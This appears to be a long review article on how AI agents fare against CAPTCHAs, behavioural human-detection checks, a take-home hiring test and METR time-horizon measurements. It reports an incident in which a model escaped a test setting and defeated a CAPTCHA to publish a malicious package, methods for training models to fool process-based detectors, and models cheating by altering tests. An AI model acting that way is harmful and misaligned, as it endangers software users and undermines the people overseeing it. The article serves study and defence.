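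The weakness varied by puzzle type. After seeing two solved examples, GPT-5 improved from 0% to 50% on rotation and from 10% to 25% on clicking in order, but stayed at 0% on the other four types. Wang and colleagues therefore considered rotation nearly broken. They advised websites to favour tasks that require precise positions and counting, and to keep retesting them against new models.

The paper also accounts for retries and costs. With three independent tries, a model that solves 40% of puzzles gets through about 78% of the time. For the types that models handled well, each solved puzzle cost under ten cents. The paper estimates that paid human solvers charge between half a cent and two cents. So at the end of 2025, relaying a puzzle to a person was often still the cheaper way to cheat, even when a model could solve it.

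### Puzzles selected because models fail them

In February 2026, much of the team behind Open CaptchaWorld published a successor, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026). It reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, both released at the end of 2025, solved every animal-selection puzzle in the 2025 set. On "Bingo", where the solver swaps two squares of a grid to complete a line, they reached 80% to 90%. The human advantage on these types of puzzle had lasted well under a year, though the paper gives no new overall score for the 2025 set.

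According to the paper, agents can solve the old puzzles because these break down into short steps. An agent can take a screenshot, write out the grid as text, look for a swap that works and click twice, checking each step. Liu and colleagues wanted puzzles that are hard to solve this way. In some, a shape appears only through motion, so no single screenshot contains the answer. Others require the solver to count holes, fold a box mentally, judge shadows or drag pieces accurately.

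People solved 98.8% of puzzles across the resulting 27 types, taking 31 seconds on average. The best agent, which used GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9%, about one-seventeenth of the human rate. Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 3.0%, and three other models solved around 1% each. If one submission in ten came from a model, a pass would lower the chance that a given submission came from a model from 10% to about 0.7%. This is by far the strongest presence check among the new puzzles.

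Some of that strength comes from how the puzzles were selected. The researchers tested each candidate puzzle type on Gemini 3 Flash and on people, and kept it only if the model solved fewer than 30% of a pilot set and people solved more than 90%. This is a sensible way to build a CAPTCHA, but it means the results describe the weak spots of models from the winter of 2025–26 and do not show that people are generally 17 times better at interactive tasks.

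Several details suggest that the gap could close unevenly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 60% on one jigsaw type and zero on almost everything else. On a smaller set of 135 puzzles, the same model scored 0%, 1.5% or 4.4% depending on which agent software controlled the browser. More reasoning raised Gemini 3 Flash's score only from 0.6% to 3.2%. If agents fail partly because of how they view the page and use the mouse, better software could help even without a better model. An agent that watched video instead of occasional screenshots might do much better on the motion puzzles.

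Liu and colleagues argue that an attack would be ruinously expensive, which fits GPT-5.2 but not Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2's run cost $3,122. Its scores for each puzzle type are all multiples of 20 points, so it seems to have attempted five puzzles of each type and solved 8 of 135, at about $390 per success. Gemini 3 Flash's run cost $6.50. Spread over the full set of 519 puzzles, that is just over a cent per attempt and about 39 cents per success. Someone who earned a dollar for each pass could make money with it if the website allowed unlimited attempts. If the website blocked visitors after five failures, the model would get through about 15% of the time. A paid human solver would be cheaper than either model and would nearly always pass.

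### The ARC-AGI precedent

The ARC-AGI tests have been rebuilt in this way for longer. They are meant to measure progress in AI, not to guard websites, but they too consist of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for models. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Models did badly for five years. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power.

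When the second version came out in March 2025, leading reasoning models scored below 10%. By December, GPT-5.2 scored above 50%. The third version, launched in March 2026, replaced the still grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, and leading models scored below 1% at launch. Making the test interactive had reopened the gap between humans and models, as it had for CAPTCHAs. But the launch scores are a poor guide to models at the end of 2026, because the second version's launch scores were badly out of date after nine months.

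### Clutter and action records

By June 2026 the best agent could solve most ordinary interactive puzzles. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle in *HLL* (short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), including sliders, jigsaws, icon sequences and scrambled tiles. They then changed the conditions in three ways to see what lowered the scores. The first change surrounded the puzzle with irrelevant or deceptive page content. The second made five of the types harder, for example by requiring more exact alignment. The third, applied to eight types, counted a right answer only if the record of clicks and drags showed a valid way of reaching it.

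| Average success | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder variants (5 types) | Answer only (8 types) | Answer and action record (same 8 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |

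The other three models, GLM-5V, MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen-Max, never averaged above 21%.

The 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 is the main reason to think that the advantage people had in May 2025 lasted only about a year. This is a rough estimate because the two tests used different puzzles and the later test's main results include no human pass rate. People solved 93.3% of the Open CaptchaWorld puzzles and 71% to 81% of hCaptcha's image puzzles. If they did about as well on the later test, a pass on a clean page would be almost no evidence that someone hadn't used the best model.

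Clutter lowered Opus 4.6's average score by about 11 points and left GPT-5.4's unchanged, but scores on individual puzzle types changed a lot in both directions. With clutter, GPT-5.4 rose from 68.5% to 100% on sliders and fell from 61.5% to 26% on rearranging a board. Clutter is unlikely to make a slider easier, so some of these differences probably come from the particular puzzles or from chance, and small gaps between models in the table are weak evidence of a real difference.

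Making the puzzles harder had a bigger effect. Opus 4.6 averaged about 98% on the standard versions of the same five types, and 36 points less on the harder versions. As with distorted text, whether this helps a website depends on how many points people would lose.

Requiring a valid action record lowered scores the most. Opus 4.6 dropped from 98.25% to 10% on sliders, and from 96.5% to zero on restoring scrambled tiles. Its final answers had been right, but it did not produce the clicks or continuous drag that the checker required. Gemini 3.1 Pro performed best under this requirement and still solved 90% of the board puzzles.

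Even so, the gain for a website may be modest. If people passed the version with action records 95% of the time, against Gemini 3.1 Pro's 45%, the likelihood ratio would be 2.1, slightly below Open CaptchaWorld's ratio in 2025 with answers alone. The ratio would be lower if the checker also rejected people who clicked off-centre or dragged in an unusual way. Action records are a form of process evidence, meaning evidence of how an answer was produced. The checker may also have to assess agents built to imitate human movement.

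Across the 2025 and 2026 tests, clicking small objects in a set order stayed difficult for AI the longest. In COGNITION, GPT-5 solved 10% of these puzzles, or 25% with examples. In HLL, Opus 4.6 solved 96.5% when the objects were parts of a natural picture but only 55.5% when they were icons, and no other model got above 33% on the icons. Opus 4.6 fell to 38% with a cluttered page and to 20% with an action record. Restoring tiles also remained hard for every model except Opus 4.6. By contrast, four of the eight models read distorted text perfectly.

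### Two reports from September 2026

In September 2026, two news stories seemed to conflict on how well AI could solve CAPTCHAs. In one, a powerful Anthropic model had struggled for hundreds of pages with a commercial CAPTCHA. In the other, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed a game made up entirely of CAPTCHA-like puzzles. The security researcher Bruce Schneier compared the two stories and was unsure what to believe (Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*).

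According to Anthropic (2026), a contractor's misconfigured test environment gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the real internet during a security exercise. The model set out to plant a malicious package on PyPI, a public site that distributes most Python software. It needed an account to do this, and the sign-up page had a CAPTCHA from hCaptcha.

The transcript of the model's reasoning and actions runs to 1,022 pages (Capelouto, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, 2026). A TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026) describes the model working on a CAPTCHA solver from page 45 to page 140, and stuck on the CAPTCHA again from page 480 to page 505. According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the model read a distorted-text CAPTCHA without trouble but had difficulty finding the odd one out among pictures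 of animals, such as nearly identical crocodiles.

The model's later answers seem to have been correct but too late. It reasoned for more than two minutes per puzzle, and by then the website's security token had expired. Once it worked faster, it got past the CAPTCHA and continued the attack, publishing three versions of the package, which 15 real systems installed.

GPT-6 Astra's puzzles came from "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game by Neal Agarwal. Its 48 levels include reading distorted text, drawing a circle, keeping a rhythm and parking a car, and anyone who finishes receives a certificate of humanity. Sharif Shameem, a developer at OpenAI, showed that Astra had solved all 48 by looking at the screen and operating the mouse and keyboard, the Korean news agency Yonhap reported (심 (2026), in *[AI돋보기] AI도 '인간 인증' 통과…이제 사람은 어떻게 증명할까*). Yonhap also noted that the game is not a commercial CAPTCHA,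 so the result doesn't mean that Astra can defeat the security of real websites.

The two stories are compatible because both models eventually passed, though Astra did so more easily. Astra was a different model and worked directly on the screen, while Mythos 5 spent much of its effort writing software to solve the puzzles. The game also allows trial and error, whereas on PyPI each slow answer sent Mythos 5 back to a new puzzle. A player who solved 90% of the game's levels at the first try would have only about a 0.6% chance of clearing 48 in a row without a retry, so Astra was either close to perfect or used some retries.

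In those later attempts, the time limit hindered Mythos 5 more than the pictures did, much as it had hindered GPT-5 on reCAPTCHA. People take about 18 to 32 seconds to solve hCaptcha's image puzzles, so a two-minute limit gives most of them plenty of time. But people could easily lose this speed advantage. Mythos 5 overcame the limit within a single session, and models that reasoned less had already done better than GPT-5 in Roundtable's test.

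It is also unclear whether Astra's game separates people from models at all. One commenter on Schneier's post couldn't get past level 4, which asks the player to pick out vegetables. Another, who had reached level 21, had to look up how to win at tic-tac-toe. These are anecdotes, but if most people give up before the end, a certificate of humanity could be better evidence of a capable model than of a person.

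Mythos 5 never met an email provider's requirement for a phone number, which involved no puzzle. It tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to buy a number, but failed. It then found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

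## Judging how an answer was produced

When models solve a puzzle as well as people do, a website can still look at how the visitor solved it. People move the mouse in curves, type unevenly and make characteristic mistakes. HLL used a simple version of this check by requiring a valid record of clicks and drags.

Judging how an answer was produced easily catches agents that don't imitate people, but those built or trained to do so are much harder to catch, at least if whoever built or trained them knows what the test measures.

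### Typing and mouse movement

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website that recorded visitors' typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Manus, used it to book flights, shop and post in a forum, about 1,000 times each. So did 56 students. A classifier that saw only this behaviour told the students and the seven agents apart almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

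The agents moved the pointer and typed in obviously different ways from people. Their pointers jumped to whatever they clicked, with no movement in between. Some agents pasted their text, while Manus pressed keys one by one, an average of 1.4 milliseconds apart. People typed far more slowly and irregularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last.

Many of these habits come from the software that operates the browser, and some are settings. Skyvern, one of the two open-source agents, types with a delay of 10 milliseconds because its code sets that value. The researchers found no sign that the agents were trying to avoid detection, and they expect an arms race once agents do. Their classifier's F1 score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on tasks missing from its training data. In some of those errors, the classifier may have confused one agent with another, which matters less than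 mistaking an agent for a person.

Commercial detectors often miss obvious signs of automation. Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one agent, Manus, probably because it identifies itself. Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* describes a test in which OpenAI's Operator agent repeatedly pasted text and clicked the exact centre of every button, yet Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gave it a high score for being human. Roundtable co-founder Agrawal concludes that such systems mainly check the browser, internet address and cookies.

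Roundtable sells an alternative called Proof of Human, and later renamed itself after the product. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares the product with four competitors. Roundtable tested each system on 150 automated sessions, split equally among simple scripts, browser-automation tools and AI agents. Its product caught over 86% of the sessions, and the weakest system caught 33%. The two systems that relied mainly on device and network data, FingerprintJS Pro and Cloudflare Turnstile, had the lowest detection rates.

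No people took part, so a system that flagged every visitor would have scored 100%. The company acknowledges this, and also that no bot was tailored to evade a particular detector. In October 2026 it published another comparison of five systems, again including its own. Two systems missed most AI agents. A third caught most agents but missed every disguised scripted browser, which follows a fixed program while posing as an ordinary visitor's browser. A detector's record against agents therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it detects older kinds of bot.

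### The Stroop task

Mouse movements are easy to record but provide little evidence of how someone thinks. Psychologists have spent decades designing tasks that provide more. In the Stroop task, introduced in 1935, a colour word appears in coloured letters, such as BLUE in green. The participant must click the button for the colour of the letters, in this case green.

Practised readers can't help reading the word. When its meaning conflicts with the colour, they have to suppress the meaning before they answer, which takes extra time and sometimes fails. Over a series of trials, people are slower on conflicting words than on matching ones. They may also slow down after a mistake. A program that looks up the colour has nothing to suppress, so it answers both kinds of word equally fast.

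To detect a program, the tester subtracts the average response time for matching words from the average for conflicting words and treats a result near zero as suspicious. But a programmer who knows this can add a random delay to every answer, make the delay a tenth of a second longer for conflicting words, and include an occasional mistake. Roundtable concedes that such a "Stroop Bot" would be easy to make, but argues that nobody knows how to copy human thinking across all tasks at once.

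### Thirty tasks

In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), Rmus, Hardy and colleagues tested 30 such tasks, nearly all from cognitive psychology, each with at most ten trials and lasting under a minute. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human. The team recruited 100 people through Prolific and kept 97, then ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the whole set 50 times each.

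Each task had one measure of output, such as accuracy or points, and one or more measures of process. In the Iowa Gambling Task, for example, the participant repeatedly picks a card from one of four decks, some riskier than others. The output measure is how well the participant does, and the process measures include how often they return to a deck after a win, leave it after a loss, or repeat the previous choice regardless of the result.

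On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' output did not differ significantly from people's. For each task, the researchers trained one classifier on output and another on process, and measured both by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Average AUC | From output | From process |
|---|---|---|
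| 13 tasks where agents matched people | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 17 tasks where they did not | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The way an answer was produced was clearly more informative than the answer itself, especially where agents answered as well as people. This was true even of ordinary CAPTCHAs. On two kinds of image grid, people and agents did equally well but clicked the squares in different orders.

A single task with an AUC of 0.88 is still a weak check. If the scores of people and agents followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that let 95% of people through would also let through about half of the agents. The likelihood ratio would be 1.9, less than the 2.3 for the best agent on Open CaptchaWorld. Combining several tasks should give stronger evidence, because the tasks' process measures overlapped little.

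Some of the differences may also reflect how the researchers connected the models to the tasks. Each agent received a screenshot and replied with an action, such as a pair of coordinates. Separate software then carried out the action, so measures of cursor movement or speed partly depend on that software.

### Whether larger models are less human-like

Roundtable's *AI Capability isn't Humanness* predicts that models will become less human-like as they grow. If that were true, process checks would get better with each generation of models, while CAPTCHAs got worse.

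Rmus and colleagues compared more models on three tasks that also work as plain text: the Iowa Gambling Task, a card-sorting task with a hidden rule that changes, and a task in which participants pay to uncover numbers before choosing. For each process measure, they calculated how many standard deviations separated the model's average from people's. The mean distance was 1.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.36 for GPT-5 and 1.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was only 0.86 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which is tiny by current standards at 1.5 billion parameters.

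The large commercial models were therefore less human-like on average, but the evidence that size is the reason is weak. Each of them was closer to people than the small Qwen model was on one of the three tasks, and Claude's high average comes mostly from the gambling task. The researchers also tested five unmodified open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. A detector classified 7%, 17%, 9%, 3% and 18% of their runs as human, from the smallest model to the largest, with no steady trend.

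### Training a model to pass

The researchers then tried to beat their own detector. One existing model, Centaur, had already been trained on more than 10 million human choices from over 160 psychology experiments. The detector classified 44% of Centaur's runs as human, compared with 8% of GPT-5's and none of Claude's or Gemini's.

Next, they trained the five open models on human data from the three tasks. One version learned only to predict people's individual choices. The other also learned to match the process measures, by minimising

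$$L=E+\lambda\sum_k w_k z_k^2,\qquad z_k=\frac{m_k-h_k}{s_k}$$

The first term, $E$, penalises wrong predictions of individual choices. In the second, $z_k$ is the model's distance from people on process measure $k$. It equals the model's value $m_k$ minus the human mean $h_k$, divided by the standard deviation among people, $s_k$. The weights $\lambda$ and $w_k$ set how much each part counts. For example, one measure might be the tendency to repeat a choice. If the model last picked deck C and now gives it a probability of 30%, it scores 0.30 on that trial. The average over all trials is $m_k$, and training pushes it towards the human mean.

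The table shows how often the detector mistook the trained models for humans, averaged over the five sizes. It also shows the results when the detector used process measures left out of training, or when the model did one of the other tasks.

| Training | Measures used in training | Left-out measures, same task | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices only | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Human choices and process measures | 66% | 39% | 20% |

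When the model had trained on the right measures, a pass was almost worthless as evidence that a person had produced the answer. Even if every person passed, the likelihood ratio could be no higher than 1.5 against a model that passes 66% of the time, or 1.1 against the best of the trained models, which passed 90.5% of the time. The detector recovered much of its strength on a different task, where the models passed 20% of the time and the ratio could be as high as 5.

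The training also used only a single high-end graphics processor and, for each model, data from about half of the 97 participants. Anyone who could get several dozen people to take a known test could attempt the same thing.

In *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, Agrawal concludes that the method is robust as long as the model does not know how it will be evaluated. That overstates the result, because models trained on some measures of a task still passed 39% of the time on measures left out of training. The tester would have to keep the tasks themselves secret or change them often.

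### Looking for human biases

*Just Be Human* (Dgani, Geva and Goldstein, November 2026) looks for human error in the answers themselves. The test consists of 11 questions from research on cognitive biases. One mentions a random number, 65, then asks what percentage of the United Nations' members are African countries. Another asks how many different committees of two can be formed from ten people (the correct answer is 45). A classifier then judges whether the set of answers resembles a person's or a model's. It doesn't consider whether the answers are correct, and it has no data on timing or mouse movements.

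The researchers recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, kept 914, and compared them with 12 language models and a survey-taking system that Westwood had built to impersonate people. To see whether the test would work on an unfamiliar model, they left each one out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on it. The average AUC was 0.993, and the AUC for Westwood's system was 0.983. Using only the three most informative questions made almost no difference.

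At a setting with 95% recall, the false-positive rate was about 1.3%. The paper does not specify whether "positive" means human or model, but passing the test would be strong evidence of a human either way. If it means model, the test catches 95% of models and wrongly flags 1.3% of people, so a pass favors a human by a likelihood ratio of about 20. If it means human, 95% of people and 1.3% of models pass, and the ratio is about 73.

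The classifier also worked on newer models. When the researchers trained it on nine older models and tested it on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the AUC was still 0.991. This is an encouraging sign that the test will keep working as new models are released.

But the 12 ordinary models made no special effort to seem human. Westwood's system did, using an invented persona and a memory of its earlier answers, but it wasn't trained on human answers to these questions. The questions are now public, so a cheat could collect answers from a few hundred people and have an agent copy one person's answers each time. The classifier would have only those answers as evidence. Dgani and colleagues suggest rotating the questions and adding other signals, such as response times.

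### Whether process is harder to copy

Agrawal argues that faking an answer is an engineering problem, but faking the process that produced it is an unsolved scientific problem. An attacker would have to work out how the brain computes and reproduce it in real time. Agrawal adds that researchers, not fraudsters, built the neural networks that defeated text CAPTCHAs, so a motive to commit fraud would not be enough to solve the problem.

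When Agrawal posted this argument on the forum Hacker News as timshell, one commenter replied that a decade earlier people had been just as sure that AI would never do what it does now. A more specific objection is that a detector observes only a limited set of measurements, not the brain itself, so an attacker has to match only those measurements. Rmus and colleagues matched them for three tasks without solving any problem in neuroscience. Centaur also weakens the point about fraudsters, because its developers built it to model human cognition and it fooled the detector far more often than ordinary models did.

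*An AI agent can complete the Attention Network Test* (2026) shows what an agent must do to copy human response times. People taking this test respond faster after a helpful cue and more slowly when nearby symbols conflict with the target, much as in the Stroop task. The researchers built an agent that took the test live on the internet and compared it with 796 people. The agent was 95.8% accurate, and conflict slowed it by 73 milliseconds. That slowdown and its scores for the two kinds of cue were within the normal human range.

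The agent was an imperfect copy. Its response times clustered around two values instead of one, because it sometimes failed to detect what was on the screen, and each response time was too similar to the previous one. Building the agent also took seven revisions, with repeated access to its results and software written for this one experiment. The researchers therefore think such agents are unlikely to be widely used soon for complex tasks like this one, but expect them to become easier to build as AI tools improve.

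In *Proof of Human as a research agenda, not a product feature*, Agrawal accepts that some models will eventually imitate human typing, but replies that a defence "doesn't need to be permanent; it needs to be economical." On this view, a process check succeeds if imitating people at scale costs more than it earns. This is more defensible than the claim about an unsolved scientific problem, and it fits the evidence so far, since copying one known test is affordable but copying a new one takes fresh work.

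A process check also seems to need secret or frequently changing measures, so it would not meet von Ahn and colleagues' requirement that a CAPTCHA's code be public.

A contractor doing human oversight can get around checks on mouse movement more simply, by asking a chatbot which of two replies is better and then clicking the answer personally. The record shows real human movement even though the chatbot chose the answer. Checks on crowd workers' keystrokes have the same problem when someone retypes a model's text. To learn whether the person made the judgement, an employer would need evidence about the reading and thinking that came before the click.

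### Privacy and people who behave unusually

Collecting that evidence requires watching people closely. BioCatch, whose software three of the four largest American banks use, records 3,000 behavioural measurements per session across 17 billion sessions a month, according to Agrawal. Roundtable presents its method as less invasive than biometric scans or tracking cookies. But Agrawal also wants to force attackers to imitate a particular person consistently over time, and a detector can check this only against a record of how that person normally behaves.

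People whose behaviour is unusual may also fail these checks. A blind reader of Agrawal's Hacker News post asked how the system treats people who use screen readers, and how many real people it should block to keep bots out. Someone who navigates by keyboard may hardly move the mouse, and FP-Agent found that a lack of mouse movement was one of the clearest signs of an agent. That study's human participants were all undergraduates. Dgani and colleagues removed 43 people who took longer than 15 minutes, so their error rate does not cover very slow respondents.

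In February 2026, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues cited unusual patterns in response times when they suggested, in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (2026), that bots might have entered one of their datasets. Chetverikov replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) that unusual response times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), the original group accepted that its markers could not establish that bots were present. It kept its wider warning and supported it with videos of bots completing three typical experiments with only prompting.

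Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations when few submissions come from models. If 1% of 10,000 submissions came from models, a check that caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the rest would flag 95 submissions from models and about 129 from people.

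## Long tasks: a hiring test that had to be redesigned for each new model

Someone can pass a check on mouse movements and typing by clicking or retyping a chatbot's answer. Another approach is to set a task so long that no available model can do it well. Anthropic tried this in a take-home test for performance engineers, who make AI software run faster. Tristan Hume, who designed the test and leads the company's performance optimisation team, tells the test's history in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*.

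Hume wanted a task of several hours because it resembles the job more closely than a 50-minute interview does and gives candidates time to study an unfamiliar system and build tools for it. Longer problems were also harder for AI to solve completely, so candidates could use AI, as they would at work, and still have to show their own skill. Though a high score didn't prove that a candidate had worked without AI, it showed that they had added something the model could not supply, which an employer also needs from a human overseer. Nobody watched the candidates, so one who relayed the problem to a more skilled friend could have passed any version of the test.

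### Making a slow program fast

Candidates receive a working but slow program for an imaginary computer chip that runs only in simulation. The chip can run several kinds of instruction in the same clock cycle, its basic time step, and apply one instruction to many numbers at once. The starting program uses neither ability and sends values down a branching tree one operation at a time. Candidates rewrite it to produce the same results in fewer cycles, and their score is the cycle count.

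A computer can grade this exactly, and even strong candidates don't run out of improvements to make. About 1,000 people took the test in its first year and a half, and Anthropic hired dozens of them. The evidence that it predicted good work is anecdotal. The top scorer in an early batch soon found a way round a compiler bug that was blocking a launch, and several of the team's best engineers had come straight from undergraduate degrees, with little experience on their résumés.

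### Three versions and a failed replacement

Version 1, introduced in early 2024, had a four-hour limit. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4, which wrote a faster program than almost any candidate had. The test could still identify the very best candidates, but an ordinary good score no longer showed that the candidate had contributed anything.

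For version 2, Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and made that the new starting point. The new version also had extra chip features and a time limit of two hours instead of four. The limit was shorter because candidates found it hard to set aside four hours, which delayed hiring by several weeks.

Version 2 lasted until Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. In an early trial, the model met the passing threshold in under an hour, then concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory speed ruled out further progress, and stopped. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found the trick it had missed. After two hours it had matched the best score any person had achieved in that time, and that person had relied heavily on Claude 4. The hint makes this trial less impressive, but when run in Anthropic's own software for long tasks, the model also beat people's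 two-hour scores.

Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume didn't want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI on the job. Others suggested requiring candidates to score much better than Claude does alone. But people usually spend half of the two hours reading the problem, so anyone trying to steer Claude would be constantly behind, and the best strategy might be to just watch. A person who approves a fast coding agent's actions is in much the same position.

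Hume next tried a harder problem from real work at Anthropic, rearranging a table of numbers on a chip without causing congestion in memory access. Opus 4.5 found a shortcut Hume hadn't thought of, reorganising the whole computation so that the data no longer needed rearranging. When Hume ruled out that approach, the model got stuck, but it solved the problem when allowed to reason for longer. Engineers have struggled with similar problems on many kinds of chip, so the model's training data contained plenty of relevant material. Hume never gave this replacement test to candidates.

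Version 3 no longer resembles the job. Candidates solve puzzles inspired by Zachtronics games, in which they try to write the shortest program using a tiny and awkward set of instructions. They get no debugging tools, and deciding whether to build some is part of the test. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle, and colleagues who knew the problem less well than Hume confirmed that people could outperform the model.

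### Scores with unlimited time

In January 2026 Anthropic released the original test as an open challenge with no time limit. The released version uses the same chip as version 2, so their scores are comparable. According to documentation of the challenge on Mintlify, a site that hosts software manuals, the released version starts with a program that takes 147,734 cycles, while candidates for version 2 started with one that took 18,532. The table combines Hume's figures with later runs listed in Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, which describes a community leaderboard unconnected with Anthropic.

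| Model | Working time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 |
| GLM 5.2 | 3 hours | 1,990 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session | About 2 hours | 1,790 (about equal to the best person in 2 hours) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than 2 hours | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| GLM 5.2 | 48 hours | 1,404 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 |
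| Claude Opus 4.5, improved software | Many hours | 1,363 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |

Hume reported that, at the time of release, the fastest code people had written with unlimited time was still substantially better than anything Claude had produced. Working nearly six times as long reduced Opus 4.5's cycle count by only 6%. People who kept working had written complete optimising compilers.

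That lead may since have disappeared. In a single four-hour run, Fable 5, released in June 2026, found a solution that needed 27% fewer cycles than Opus 4.5's best. Anthropic has not disclosed the best human score, so outsiders can't compare it directly with Fable 5's. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News reported reaching 1,112 cycles, mostly by hand, over a week of evenings. Fable 5's score is 10% better, but that comparison holds only if the commenter took version 2 of the test, because version 1 used a different chip. Paradigm also warns that its model results are from single runs that others may not be able to reproduce.

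Some entries in the open challenge were also faked in a cruder way. According to Mintlify, every first-day entry below 1,300 cycles was invalid because language models had altered the tests to make the problem easier. Paradigm guards against this by running each solution in its own simulator on nine new sets of random inputs.

Even when candidates do contribute, an employer comparing their scores would partly be comparing the models they used. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, people spent eight hours speeding up a program for training AI models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6.

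### METR's time horizons

The take-home is one test at one company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured more broadly how the length of tasks that models can do has changed. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do a large set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents attempt each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the task takes people, not how long the agent works,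 and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's newest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). The best models now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to the news report *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

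The table's figures for 2025 and early 2026 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | METR published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
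| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

The longer horizons are much less certain than the shorter ones. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR used until the November update take people 16 hours or more, and METR called measurements above that length unreliable. Because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, its horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal notes that their human completion times are mostly estimates.

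The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-analysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

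METR warns that its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic grading, which most real work lacks. It also warns that the human times are those of a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, and that someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

### How long a long task lasts

These measurements allow a rough forecast of a test's lifetime. Suppose that the best model's horizon is $H$ today and doubles every $D$ months. After $t$ months it will be $H\times 2^{t/D}$. Setting this equal to the test's length $L$ and solving for $t$ gives

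$$t=D\log_2\frac{L}{H}$$

If the test is four times as long as the horizon, and the horizon doubles every four months, the test will work for eight months, until the horizon has doubled twice. Making the test twice as long adds only one more doubling time, or four months.

The first two versions of the take-home each provide a check on the formula. When version 2 began, the best time horizon was about the same as o3's. For version 1, extrapolating back from o3 with ryan_greenblatt's doubling times gives a best horizon of about 15 minutes in early 2024.

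| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 4 hours | 2 hours |
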